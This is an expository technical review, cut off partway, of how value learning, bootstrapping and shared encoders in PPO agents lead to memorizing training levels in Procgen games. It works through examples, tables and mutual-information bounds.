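# Temporal-difference value targets and memorization in reinforcement-learning encoders

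## Value learning, shared encoders and training levels

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring reward. Researchers often train agents on video games, with the screen image as the only input, and for years they usually tested them on the same levels used for training. When some groups held levels back for testing, they found that an agent can play 200 training levels of a game well and do much worse on new levels, although the rules, objects and goal are the same.

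The gap between scores on training levels and new levels is large in Maze, a small game in which a mouse looks for a piece of cheese. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 200 mazes with a standard algorithm. The agents averaged 9.1 points out of 10 on those mazes and 5.5 on new ones. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy on the game with the screen masked, and it still scored about 5, presumably because many of the mazes are small enough to solve by wandering about. Seeing the screen therefore added only about half a point on unfamiliar mazes. In Heist, a game of locks and keys, the standard algorithm's score dropped from 7.1 to 2.5, which is below the masked policy's 3.5. The drop is much smaller in other games,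 such as FruitBot, a scrolling game about collecting fruit, where the score fell from 28.8 to 26.2.

The generalization gap is an agent's average score on training levels minus its average score on unseen levels. Several research groups attribute part of this gap to a component of the agent that only predicts how much reward is still to come.

### Rewards, returns and value targets

At each time step $t$ the game is in a state $s_t$, which comprises everything that matters for what happens next. The agent receives an observation of that state, here an image, which may leave a good deal out: most of a long level lies off the screen. A policy, written $\pi$, turns the observation into a probability for each available action. The agent draws an action, the game moves to its next state, and the agent receives a reward $r_t$, a single number that is often zero. The return from time $t$ is the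 sum of rewards from then until the episode ends, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.999$, the usual setting for the games above, a reward 100 steps away counts about 90% as much as an immediate one.

The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the average return that an agent can expect from state $s$ if it keeps to policy $\pi$. It depends on how far off the reward is. It also depends on the policy, so the correct values change every time the policy improves. The agent has to learn them. It makes a prediction $V(s_t)$, compares it with a number that serves as the value target, and moves the prediction a fraction $\alpha$ of the way toward that target:

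$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,[\text{target} - V(s_t)]$$

This form of the rule suits an agent that keeps a table with one entry per state. An agent that uses a neural network instead takes a gradient step on the squared difference between prediction and target. Since all states share the same weights, that step also shifts the predictions at other states, an effect called interference.

Methods of value learning differ mainly in the target. A Monte Carlo target is the return $G_t$ that the agent actually collected. One-step temporal-difference (TD) learning does not wait for the end of the episode. Its target is $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$, the next reward plus the network's own discounted prediction at the next state. Building a target partly from one's own later prediction is bootstrapping. TD($\lambda$) covers the ground in between by averaging over targets that look $n$ steps ahead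 before they fall back on a prediction:

$$G_t^{(n)} = r_t + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n V(s_{t+n}), \qquad G_t^{\lambda} = (1-\lambda)\sum_{n \ge 1} \lambda^{n-1} G_t^{(n)}$$

If $n$ runs past the end of the episode, the $n$-step target is $G_t$. At $\lambda = 0$ the average is just the one-step target, and at $\lambda = 1$ it is the Monte Carlo target.

An example episode has three steps, through states $s_0$, $s_1$ and $s_2$, with rewards 0, 0 and 10. The parameters are $\gamma = 0.9$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, and the current predictions are 2, 4 and 6. The table shows each method's target, computed from these current predictions, and the new prediction after the arrow.

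| State | Old prediction | Monte Carlo | One-step TD | TD(0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s_0$ | 2 | 8.1 → 5.05 | 3.6 → 2.8 | 5.04 → 3.52 |
| $s_1$ | 4 | 9 → 6.5 | 5.4 → 4.7 | 7.2 → 5.6 |
| $s_2$ | 6 | 10 → 8 | 10 → 8 | 10 → 8 |

For $s_0$, the Monte Carlo target is the final reward discounted twice, $0.9^2 \times 10 = 8.1$. The one-step target is $0.9 \times 4 = 3.6$, which does not include the reward of 10. That reward has so far affected only $s_2$, and will reach $s_1$ and then $s_0$ only in further episodes. TD(0.5) weights the one-step, two-step and full returns from $s_0$ by one half, one quarter and one quarter, so its target is $0.5 \times 3.6 + 0.25 \times 4.86 + 0.25 \times 8.1 = 5.04$.

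One reason to bootstrap instead of using the observed return is to reduce noise. A single return reflects every lucky and unlucky event up to the end of the episode, while a prediction at the next state averages over many earlier visits. Bootstrapping also introduces bias, since a wrong prediction at one state affects the targets of the states before it. In the table-based case, Monte Carlo learning settles on the values that fit the observed returns most closely. If an agent has passed through a state only once and that episode earned no reward, Monte Carlo learning gives the state a value of zero, however well other episodes went from the next state onward. One-step TD gives it the discounted value of that next state. Bootstrapping is therefore less prone to memorizing single episodes on small problems, yet one explanation of the generalization gap is that bootstrapping causes it.

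The agents in these studies mostly use $\lambda = 0.95$. In the three-step episode, this gives $s_0$ a target of 7.72, close to the Monte Carlo target of 8.1. The actual return counts for much less in a long episode. With 50 steps to go and a reward only at the end, its weight is $0.95^{49}$, or about 8%. The other 92% goes to shorter returns that contain only the network's own predictions.

### The advantage, PPO and the shared encoder

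An actor-critic agent has a part that chooses actions, the actor, and a part that predicts value, the critic. The critic has no direct say in what the agent does. Its predictions serve as a yardstick: when an action turns out better than the critic predicted, training makes that action more likely. The quantity that matters is the advantage,

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s),$$

where $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from there. A positive advantage means that the action beats the policy's average behavior in that state.

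Nobody knows the true advantage, so the agent has to estimate it. The usual estimator in this line of work is the one that Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, analyzed. It is a discounted sum of TD errors, the differences between one-step targets and predictions:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

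In the three-step episode the TD errors are 1.6, 1.4 and 4, so at $\lambda = 0.5$ the advantage estimate for the first action is $1.6 + 0.45 \times 1.4 + 0.45^2 \times 4 = 3.04$. Adding the old prediction of 2 gives 5.04, the TD(0.5) target in the table, so the same calculation gives both the actor's advantage and the critic's target. At $\lambda = 1$ errors in the critic add no bias to the policy update, but the estimate is noisy. Lower values of $\lambda$ reduce the noise but allow the critic's errors to bias the update.

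Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is the standard algorithm in the studies of the generalization gap. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, described it as a loop. The current policy plays a fixed number of steps in several copies of the environment. The algorithm computes advantages for those steps, makes several passes of gradient updates over the batch, and then collects a new batch with the updated policy. To keep the policy from moving too far on one batch, PPO tracks the ratio $\rho_t$ between the new and the old probability of each action taken, and maximizes

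$$L^{CLIP} = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right].$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$ and a positive advantage, the objective stops increasing once an action is more than 1.2 times as likely as before, so the gradient for that step is zero.

In an agent that works from images, most of the network is an encoder, a stack of layers that turns the image into a list of numbers called features. A small policy head computes action probabilities from the features, and a small value head computes a value. The policy and value function can have separate encoders. Schulman and colleagues kept the two networks separate in their tests on simulated robots, where the policy was a small network and the input was not an image, but image-based agents usually share one encoder. According to *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization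 in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), sharing is attractive because features learned for one objective can help the other. Raileanu and Fergus add that the policy's own gradients are sparse and noisy, whereas value prediction gives the encoder a denser signal for learning to process images.

Sharing means that a single objective has to train everything:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[L_t^{CLIP} - c_1\left(V(s_t) - V_t^{targ}\right)^2 + c_2\, S_t\right]$$

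Here $V_t^{targ}$ is the value target, $S_t$ is a bonus for keeping the policy random enough to explore, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are fixed weights. The policy head gets gradients only from the policy and exploration terms, and the value head only from the squared error. The encoder gets gradients from all of them. Writing $\eta$ for the encoder's weights, the value term contributes

$$-2c_1\left(V(s_t) - V_t^{targ}\right)\nabla_\eta V(s_t).$$

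Value learning can alter behavior through the shared encoder. Training moves the encoder toward features that reduce the value error, whether or not they are relevant to choosing actions. If identifying the training level reduces that error, the encoder will tend to make levels distinguishable, and the policy head can then use that level-specific information too.

*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the harm of memorization with an invented example in which an agent inspects parts on an assembly line. The agent could learn what a defective part looks like, or it could learn that three objects on the line mean level 1, where the triangle is the part to reject. Both rules give perfect scores in training, but only the rule about defects is useful on a new level.

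### The Procgen protocol

Measuring this requires many levels that differ only in detail. The usual source is Procgen, a benchmark that Cobbe and colleagues built at OpenAI. It has 16 games, including Maze, Heist and FruitBot. A program generates each level from a seed, an integer that fixes the layout, background, artwork and enemy placement for the whole episode. All the games give the agent a 64-by-64-pixel color image and the same 15 possible actions.

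The experimenter trains the agent only on levels from a fixed set of seeds, then tests it on levels from the full range of seeds, almost all of which are new to the agent. The recommended setup is 200 training levels and 25 million time steps in easy mode, and 500 levels and 200 million steps in hard mode. Most later studies use easy mode because it takes much less compute. Raileanu and Fergus, for instance, trained on seeds 1 to 200.

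With the standard settings, PPO in easy mode runs 64 copies of the game for 256 steps each, which makes 16,384 steps per batch, and goes over each batch three times. Training consists of roughly 1,500 such rounds, each with new data and new value targets. An agent spends on average 125,000 steps on each of its 200 levels, which gives it ample opportunity to learn them individually.

Scoring scales differ between games, so studies often report a normalized return, $(R - R_{min})/(R_{max} - R_{min})$, with the masked-screen score as $R_{min}$. The Maze agents described at the beginning have a normalized return of 0.82 on training levels and 0.10 on new ones.

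Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents on one fixed sequence of levels, roughly as in the Atari games that the field had long used as benchmarks. In most games, the agents became competent at the first several levels. But tests on the same kinds of levels in random order showed that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

### How the gap shrinks as levels are added

The first careful measurements came from CoinRun, a platform game that later became part of Procgen. The player starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin at the far right. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2019, first circulated in 2018), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues trained PPO agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and on an unlimited supply. Every agent trained for 256 million steps, so those with more levels spent less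 time on each. The figures below are for the larger of two networks, averaged over five runs. The scores are presumably percentages of levels solved, since the coin is the only reward.

| Training levels | Training score | Score on new levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 32.8 |
| 500 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 18.9 |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 12.9 |
| 2,000 | 97.8 | 90.9 | 6.9 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 1.8 |
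| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 0.3 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | −0.2 |

These scores are not comparable with those in later studies, because the original game painted the player's velocity onto the screen as two small squares and the Procgen version does not, which makes it considerably harder. The pattern still carries over. Training scores barely change across the whole range, and almost all of the change is in performance on unseen levels. In hard-mode Procgen, Cobbe and colleagues likewise found strong overfitting to small training sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance.

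The number of training levels needed to generalize depends on the game and the network. In RandomMazes, a maze game in which the agent sees only the cells around it, the CoinRun study still found a generalization gap of 5.6 points at 32,000 levels. In CoinRun, a larger network memorized no more than a smaller one and benefited much more from additional levels. After training on 100 levels, the larger network scored 66.6 on new levels and the smaller one 66.8. After training on 4,000, they scored 95.9 and 78.4.

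Standard remedies from other parts of machine learning also narrowed the gap. With 500 training levels, Cobbe and colleagues improved scores on new levels by penalizing large weights, covering random patches of the image, and normalizing activations within each batch. Adding randomness to the agent's actions helped more than any of these. Combining several of the image and weight methods added only a small improvement, so they suspected that the methods all addressed similar underlying causes. They did not identify those causes. Measuring performance at different numbers of levels cannot identify them either, because more levels make any kind of memorization harder, whichever part of the training encourages it.

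### Four explanations

Later work offers four candidates.

- **Value targets.** Predicting value accurately requires knowing things about a particular level, such as how many steps remain in it (in the platform game Ninja, two openings that call for the same action can have different values), so a shared encoder learns to tell levels apart.
- **Bootstrapping.** Learning from one's own changing predictions pushes a network toward treating each state separately, as a lookup table would, so that little of what it learns at one state carries over to others.
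- **Changing targets.** The policy and its values keep shifting during training, and a network that has spent its early life fitting outdated targets ends up with features that generalize worse than those of a network trained only on the final ones.
- **Too little varied data.** Predicting value is a useful exercise for an encoder, and it leads to memorization only when the updates draw on too few levels or too small a batch of experience.

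These explanations could all be true at once, but they make different predictions. If the value-target explanation is right, an agent trained on pure Monte Carlo targets should still learn features that identify the level. If bootstrapping is the cause, those features should identify the level much less. Ordinary PPO can't distinguish between these two explanations because, at $\lambda = 0.95$, its targets blend Monte Carlo returns with bootstrapped value estimates. If changing targets are the cause, a new network that learns from a finished agent should generalize better than the agent did, even when it learns to copy values. If the value-target explanation is right, how well the new network generalizes should depend heavily on whether it copies values or only actions.

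Another question is whether the actor's encoder loses its level cues when value gradients no longer reach it. The last disagreement is over whether value prediction can ever benefit the actor's features, and published results already conflict. Garcin and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which training the actor's features to predict value improved generalization, and two others in which PPO agents with a shared encoder generalized better when their value predictions were less accurate.

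## The view that value targets themselves are specific to a level

Ninja is a Procgen platform game in which the goal always lies to the right. Raileanu and Fergus use two of its levels to explain the generalization gap. The opening screens show the player, the bombs and the platform in the same arrangement, and differ only in the background and the color of the walls. The best action in both is to move right and see what comes next. But a trained PPO agent finishes the first level in 24 steps and the second in 50.

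The only reward in Ninja is 10 points for reaching the goal. With a discount factor of 0.999, the opening screen is worth $10 \times 0.999^{24} \approx 9.76$ in the short level and $10 \times 0.999^{50} \approx 9.51$ in the long one. The rest of the level is off screen, so the critic cannot tell from the player, the bombs or the platform which value is correct. It can get both right only by using another cue, such as the background, which is black in the short level and blue in the long one. The critic can learn that black means a higher value, but this rule does not help on new levels because the color does not affect the distance to the goal. The background pattern can also vary slightly along a level, so the critic can use it as a cue to the number of remaining steps at later points too.

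Predicting value accurately takes more information than choosing the right action, which Raileanu and Fergus call the policy-value representation asymmetry. When the policy and value function share an encoder, the policy can come to depend on the background too. Since the argument is about the true values of the two screens, it applies to both Monte Carlo and bootstrapped targets.

### What a critic gains by recognizing the level

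Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024), in *DRED*, state the argument in general terms. The value of an observation $o$ in level $i$ is the sum of two parts:

$$V_i(o) = V_C(o) + v_i(o)$$

The common value $V_C$ is the average over all levels in which the observation could occur. The offset $v_i$ is the part specific to level $i$, and the offsets average to zero. If the two Ninja levels were the only ones and equally likely, the common value would be 9.64 and the offsets +0.13 and −0.13. A critic that cannot tell the levels apart does best by predicting 9.64, which leaves a mean squared error of about 0.016. To remove that error, the critic has to identify the level and learn its offset. On a new level, the common value is the best prediction available, so a critic that predicts new levels as well as possible has a higher training loss than one that has memorized the training levels' offsets.

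An error of 0.13 on a scale of 10 is small, so differences in length alone may not put much pressure on the encoder. Differences in difficulty should matter more. PPO averages 7.3 points on Ninja's training levels, so it fails in roughly 27% of episodes. If the failures all fell on particular levels, those levels would be worth 0 and the others about 9.6. A critic that could not tell them apart would have a mean squared error of about 18, over a thousand times as large as in the example. Real failures are surely less concentrated, but a level that the agent usually wins and one that it usually loses still differ in value far more than a 24-step level and a 50-step level do. Raileanu and Fergus write mostly about length, but their argument is stronger if it includes difficulty.

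### Evidence from the critic's predictions

For an agent that always reaches the goal, the true value with $k$ steps to go is $10 \times 0.999^k$, or roughly $10 - 0.01k$, so it rises almost linearly over an episode. Raileanu and Fergus recorded the values that two PPO agents predicted during a Ninja level. The predictions of the agent trained on 200 levels rose almost linearly with the episode step, while those of the agent trained on 10,000 levels showed no such trend. Since the screen does not show the distance to the goal, the first agent must have learned something about that particular level. Raileanu and Fergus found similar patterns in other Procgen games. They also found that predictions for opening screens varied less from level to level as the number of training levels grew, as one would expect if the critic increasingly predicts the common value.

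This is good evidence that critics memorize levels, but it doesn't show whether the policy uses what the critic has memorized. Raileanu and Fergus's own agent DAAC, which has separate policy and value networks, shows the same linear trend in its value predictions and generalizes better than PPO.

Their other evidence concerns value loss, the critic's average squared error at the end of training. For each game, they trained six PPO agents for 25 million steps each, on 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 levels respectively. In both Maze and Plunder, agents trained on more levels had higher value loss but also scored better on new levels. This is surprising at first sight, because in a single environment a more accurate critic makes policy updates less noisy and so helps the agent learn.

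The correlation does not establish that accurate value prediction harms the policy, because the number of levels affects both. With 10,000 levels instead of 200, the critic has more offsets to learn and a fiftieth of the training data for each, so its loss goes up. The policy's test score also goes up, as it did in CoinRun. Both increases would occur even in an agent with separate policy and critic networks, where nothing the critic memorizes can affect the policy's features.

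A fairer test keeps the number of levels fixed. Garcin and colleagues (2024) trained PPO agents on 200 levels in each of the 16 Procgen games and varied only how often the agents played each level. One rule sampled levels uniformly, another favored levels with a high value loss, and a third favored levels that were hard to recognize from the agent's features. After training, they fitted a linear classifier to predict the level from the features in the last layer that the actor and critic share. The classifier identified the level correctly 49% of the time under uniform sampling, 35% under the value-loss rule, and 19% under the rule that favored hard-to-recognize levels. Random guessing would be correct 0.5% of the time.

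Across games and sampling rules, the amount of level-specific information in the features had a correlation of 0.60 with the generalization gap. The number of levels was constant, so it cannot explain this correlation. Level-specific information had a correlation of only −0.18 with value loss. Features shared with critics that had smaller errors tended to contain more information about the level, as expected under the value-target explanation, but the relationship is weak. This may be partly because the correlation pools 16 games whose value losses differ for reasons unrelated to memorization.

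The value-loss rule is closer to a direct test of the mechanism. Garcin and colleagues reason that a low value loss on a level suggests the critic has begun to recognize it, so playing that level less often should keep this recognition from developing further. On average, the rule reduced both level-specific information and the generalization gap. But level-specific information increased in 5 of the 16 games, including Maze and Heist, and the rule changes the policy's training data as well as the critic's.

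### Timers, scenery and other reasons to memorize

Some games display a cue to progress on the screen. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog*, rewarding them for moving forward, and tested them on 11 others. Saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the top left corner, as well as clouds and background textures. When the experimenters showed an agent only the scoreboard, it still reached a training reward of 5,000, the reward at which they stopped training the ordinary agents.

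Song and colleagues then covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training. The average reward on the test levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one standard image network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another, where the standard deviation between runs was about 40. So the scoreboard did some harm, but covering it removed only 2% to 3% of the difference between test and training rewards.

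A timer is an excellent cue for a critic because elapsed time on a familiar level predicts the remaining reward. An actor can use it too, since a Sonic level responds the same way every time and an agent can learn to jump at a certain second without looking at the obstacle. The agent that saw only the scoreboard must have learned to time its actions like this, as it had nothing else to act on. Song and colleagues attribute the effect to the correlation between these cues and progress through the level, but they did not test whether the features pick up the cues through value learning or policy learning.

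In another experiment, Song and colleagues showed that this kind of memorization can occur without a critic. They trained a policy on a linear-quadratic regulator, a textbook control problem with linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, by following the exact gradient of the cost. The policy received the state in two encodings. One was the same in every level, and the other, ten times as large, used a different random transformation in each level. All levels had identical dynamics and costs, so none was longer or harder than another. The policy still relied partly on the encoding that changed between levels, and the generalization gap grew roughly with the square root of that encoding's size. For a one-step version of the problem, they proved that gradient descent cannot remove this reliance.

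The actor can also benefit from recognizing levels. In *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues (2020) point out that the same sequence of actions always produces the same outcome in a given training level. An agent that knows the level can therefore take a running jump without first checking where it will land. They prove that a policy that uses only the information relevant to new levels can perform worse on the training levels than one that identifies them.

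Their illustration is a row of slot machines. If there are ten, and the best pays out 60% of the time and each of the others 40%, a policy that always plays the best machine wins 60% of its plays. But if training repeats a single recorded sequence of outcomes, an agent that memorizes the sequence wins nearly every play, because the probability that at least one machine pays at any given point is $1 - 0.4 \times 0.6^9 \approx 0.996$. On a fresh sequence, that agent wins about 43% of its plays. Maximizing reward is enough to produce the memorizing policy, without any value prediction.

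Bertran and colleagues found signs of the same thing in CoinRun. An agent trained on 500 levels averaged 9.74 points out of 10 on those levels and 7.47 on new ones, while an agent trained on unlimited levels averaged 9.14 and 9.05. When the second agent succeeded on the 500 levels, it took an average of 4.65 steps longer than the first, in episodes of 45 to 50 steps. On new levels it took only about 1.5 steps longer. The differences varied widely from level to level, but the averages suggest that the first agent moved faster on levels it knew.

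The Ninja example covers only the opening screen, where the same action is best in both levels. Later on, knowing what lies beyond the edge of the screen would help the actor too. The asymmetry between policy and value is therefore a matter of degree, and finding level cues in an actor's features does not show that they came from value learning.

### Level-specific information in the assembly-line example

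In their 2025 paper, Garcin and colleagues turn the asymmetry into statements about mutual information, which measures how much one learns about one quantity by observing another. It is defined as

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) - H(X,Y),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Let $Z$ stand for an encoder's features, $L$ for the training level and $V$ for the value. If the features say nothing about which of 200 equally likely levels the agent is in, $I(Z;L) = 0$. If they always identify the level, $I(Z;L) = \ln 200 \approx 5.3$ nats.

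Their assembly-line example shows what each component of the agent needs. A level fixes the parts' specifications, number and order. The agent accepts or rejects each part and earns more for a correct decision than for a mistake. Accepting a defective part ends the episode. An ideal encoder for the actor keeps everything the actor needs while making as few distinctions as possible, so it has just two feature values, one for "accept" and one for "reject".

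The critic needs different distinctions from the actor. If a correct decision earns 1 point and there is no discounting, an agent that never errs has a value equal to the number of parts left. An ideal critic's encoder therefore represents each possible number of remaining parts separately, but does not represent whether the current part is defective. An actor with only these features could do no better than reject every part to avoid ending the episode. If a shared encoder has limited capacity, the critic's distinctions can crowd out the ones the actor needs.

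Even an ideal actor's features can carry some level-specific information, so an agent's designer should not expect to reduce $I(Z;L)$ to zero. According to Lemma 4.1 of the paper, $I(Z;L)$ is above zero whenever observations contain information about the level and some feature value is more common in one level than overall. For example, if two levels are equally likely and 10% of parts are defective in one and 50% in the other, a "reject" feature makes the second level more likely. $I(Z;L)$ is then about 0.10 nats, out of a maximum of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

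The central step is to split the information that the features carry about value:

$$I(Z;V) = \underbrace{I(Z;V \mid L)}_{\text{level-invariant}} + \underbrace{I(Z;L) - I(Z;L \mid V)}_{\text{level-specific}}$$

The level-invariant part is the information the features give about value once the level is known. For the two opening screens in Ninja, this part is zero because each level has only one opening value. All the value information is therefore level-specific, and features that predict the value perfectly also identify the level perfectly. If the value depended only on the distance to a visible coin, and those distances were equally common in both levels, all the value information would be level-invariant.

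Rearranging the equation gives Lemma 4.2:

$$I(Z;L) = \left[I(Z;V) - I(Z;V \mid L)\right] + I(Z;L \mid V)$$

The bracketed term is the level-specific value information. Garcin and colleagues conclude that if it increases, so does $I(Z;L)$, and that training an actor's features to predict value can therefore cause overfitting. This casts doubt on the idea that auxiliary value training always helps. The same argument applies to features that help predict the next state.

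The conclusion assumes that the last term, $I(Z;L \mid V)$, does not fall, but it can. For example, four equally likely Ninja levels could combine a black or blue background with a length of 24 or 50 steps. An encoder that records only the color of the opening screen has $I(Z;L) = \ln 2$ and no information about value. An encoder that records only the length, through some other cue, also has $I(Z;L) = \ln 2$ but has full information about value. Moving from the first encoder to the second raises the bracketed term from zero to its maximum but leaves the total unchanged, because one level cue has replaced another. Value learning increases the total level-specific information only if the encoder discards less of it elsewhere than it gains.

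The labels can also mislead, because features with high $I(Z;L)$ may transfer well and features with high $I(Z;V \mid L)$ may not. On the assembly line, the number of remaining parts is visible, so a critic could learn to count them and would be just as accurate on new levels. Its features would still carry information about the level, since only long levels ever have eight parts to go. Conversely, an encoder that has memorized the scenery at every step of every Ninja level has much "level-invariant" value information by this definition, because the scenery indicates the number of remaining steps even when the level is known.

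### The bound on the generalization gap

Theorem 3.1 connects level-specific information to performance. If no value is larger in size than $D/2$, and $Z_A$ stands for the actor's features, then according to Garcin and colleagues

$$\text{generalization gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|} \times I(Z_A;L)},$$

where $|L|$ is the number of training levels. In a game that pays at most 10 points, $D = 20$. With 200 levels the right-hand side is $2\sqrt{I(Z_A;L)}$, and at the maximum of $\ln 200$ nats it comes to about 4.6 points.

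That figure cannot be a true ceiling. An agent that solved each of its 200 levels from a lookup table and failed on all others would have a gap of 10 points, yet its features could carry at most $\ln 200$ nats about which of the 200 levels it was in. The inequality comes from Xu and Raginsky (2017). *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms* bounded the error of a learned model by the information it carries about its entire training set. Bertran and colleagues applied this to reinforcement learning, with the set of training levels as the data and the policy as the model. The problem arises because Garcin and colleagues replaced this quantity with the information that the features carry about the current level, which is different and often much smaller.

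If a game had a million possible levels, the lookup table would reveal which 200 of them were in the training set. That is roughly 1,900 nats of information, for which the formula gives a limit of about 87 points in a game with a maximum score of 10. In some settings the correct quantity is even less useful. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) describes a model that is a deterministic function of its training data, where both are continuous. The information is then infinite, so the bound sets no finite limit.

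The table below compares the formula with measurements from the six Procgen games whose only reward is 10 points for completing the level. Garcin and colleagues measured the probe accuracy and information under uniform sampling. The gaps come from PPO scores that Raileanu and Fergus reported for the same number of levels and training steps.

| Game | Probe accuracy | Information (nats) | $2\sqrt{I}$ | Measured gap |
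|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaper | 12% | 1.06 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| CoinRun | 22% | 2.29 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| Ninja | 34% | 2.62 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Heist | 78% | 3.68 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Jumper | 64% | 3.87 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Maze | 66% | 4.27 | 4.1 | 3.6 |

In Heist, the measured gap is larger than the formula allows. A linear probe can miss information in the features, so the true limit may be somewhat higher, but even the maximum of $\ln 200$ nats would give a limit barely large enough for the measured gap. Games with more level-specific information tend to have larger gaps. That pattern, together with the correlation of 0.60 across all 16 games, is a better reason than the theorem to treat this information as a warning sign.

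Even a correct upper bound would not show that reducing the information causes better generalization. Cutting it from 5.3 to 2 nats would lower the limit from 4.6 to 2.8 points, but Ninja's gap of 1.4 is already below both limits and could stay the same. The bound also applies to the gap between scores on training levels and new levels, not to the score on new levels itself. A policy that ignores the screen carries no information about the level and has almost no gap, but it plays badly everywhere. Of the sampling rules that Garcin and colleagues compared in the 2024 experiments, the one that favored hard-to-recognize levels produced the least level-specific information and the smallest gap, but also the lowest scores on new levels.

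## The view that bootstrapping teaches a network to treat states separately

The Ninja argument concerns the true values, while Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022) examine the learning process. In *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, they argue that temporal-difference learning captures differences in value between neighboring states before the broad pattern that many states share. A network that spends its early training on those differences learns to treat states separately, so it generalizes poorly to new levels.

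The argument starts with a table of values, then moves to a network with fixed features, and finally to a network whose features change during training. The mathematics is solid for the table and gets weaker as the setting becomes more realistic.

### What interference means

Suppose a critic has weights $\theta$, and one update computed at state $s_i$ changes them to $\theta_i$. The interference of that update with another state $s_j$ is the change in the prediction there:

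$$V_{\theta_i}(s_j) - V_\theta(s_j) \approx \alpha\,\delta_i\,\nabla V(s_i)\cdot\nabla V(s_j)$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the target minus the prediction at $s_i$, and the approximation holds for a small plain gradient step of size $\alpha$. Two states interfere strongly when their predictions depend on the same weights. Interference is absent in a table, where each state has its own entry, and greatest in a critic with a single weight, where changing one prediction changes all the others.

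Lyle and colleagues take this usage from earlier experiments by Bengio and colleagues and treat interference as a precondition for generalization. If updates on training states never changed the network's output on unseen states, the network would respond to a new level exactly as it did before training. But interference does not guarantee good generalization, because an update can also make the prediction for an unseen state less accurate.

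### The order of learning in a table

Lyle and colleagues define smoothness by how much a function changes from a state to its expected successor. Under a fixed policy $\pi$, let $P$ be the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state. The variation of a function $V$ is

$$\rho(V) = \sum_s \left|\,V(s) - \mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s]\,\right|,$$

and $V$ is smooth if this sum is small. An eigenvector of $P$ is a pattern of values $v_i$ that averaging over next states only rescales, so that $Pv_i = \lambda_i v_i$. (The eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ has nothing to do with the $\lambda$ in TD($\lambda$).) Its variation is $|1-\lambda_i|\sum_s |v_i(s)|$. At $\lambda_i = 1$ the pattern does not change in expectation from one step to the next, and at $\lambda_i = -1$ it flips sign at every step.

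If $P$ has a full set of eigenvectors, any error in the predictions is a weighted sum of these patterns. To find how fast each part disappears, let $R$ be the expected reward in each state and let $t$ stand for training time instead of steps in an episode. With a small learning rate, and with chance averaged out, the one-step TD rule becomes

$$\frac{dV_t}{dt} = R + \gamma P V_t - V_t.$$

The true value function satisfies $V^\pi = R + \gamma P V^\pi$. Subtracting this from the right-hand side shows that the error $e_t = V_t - V^\pi$ changes at the rate $-(I - \gamma P)e_t$. If $c_i(t)$ is the weight of pattern $v_i$ in the error, then

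$$c_i(t) = e^{-t(1-\gamma\lambda_i)}\,c_i(0).$$

This is Observation 4.1 of the paper. In Monte Carlo learning the expected target is $V^\pi$ itself, so the error changes at the rate $-e_t$ and every $c_i$ shrinks by the same factor, $e^{-t}$. TD learning instead removes errors in non-smooth patterns faster than errors in smooth ones.

A two-state example shows the size of the effect. An agent in state A or B moves to the other state with probability 0.9 and stays put with probability 0.1. The transition matrix has a smooth eigenvector $(1, 1)$, which represents the common level of the two values and has eigenvalue 1. Its non-smooth eigenvector $(1, -1)$ represents the difference between the values and has eigenvalue $0.1 - 0.9 = -0.8$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the smooth error decays at rate $1 - 0.99 = 0.01$ and the non-smooth error at rate $1 + 0.792 = 1.792$. After one unit of time, 99%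 of the smooth error and 17% of the non-smooth error remain.

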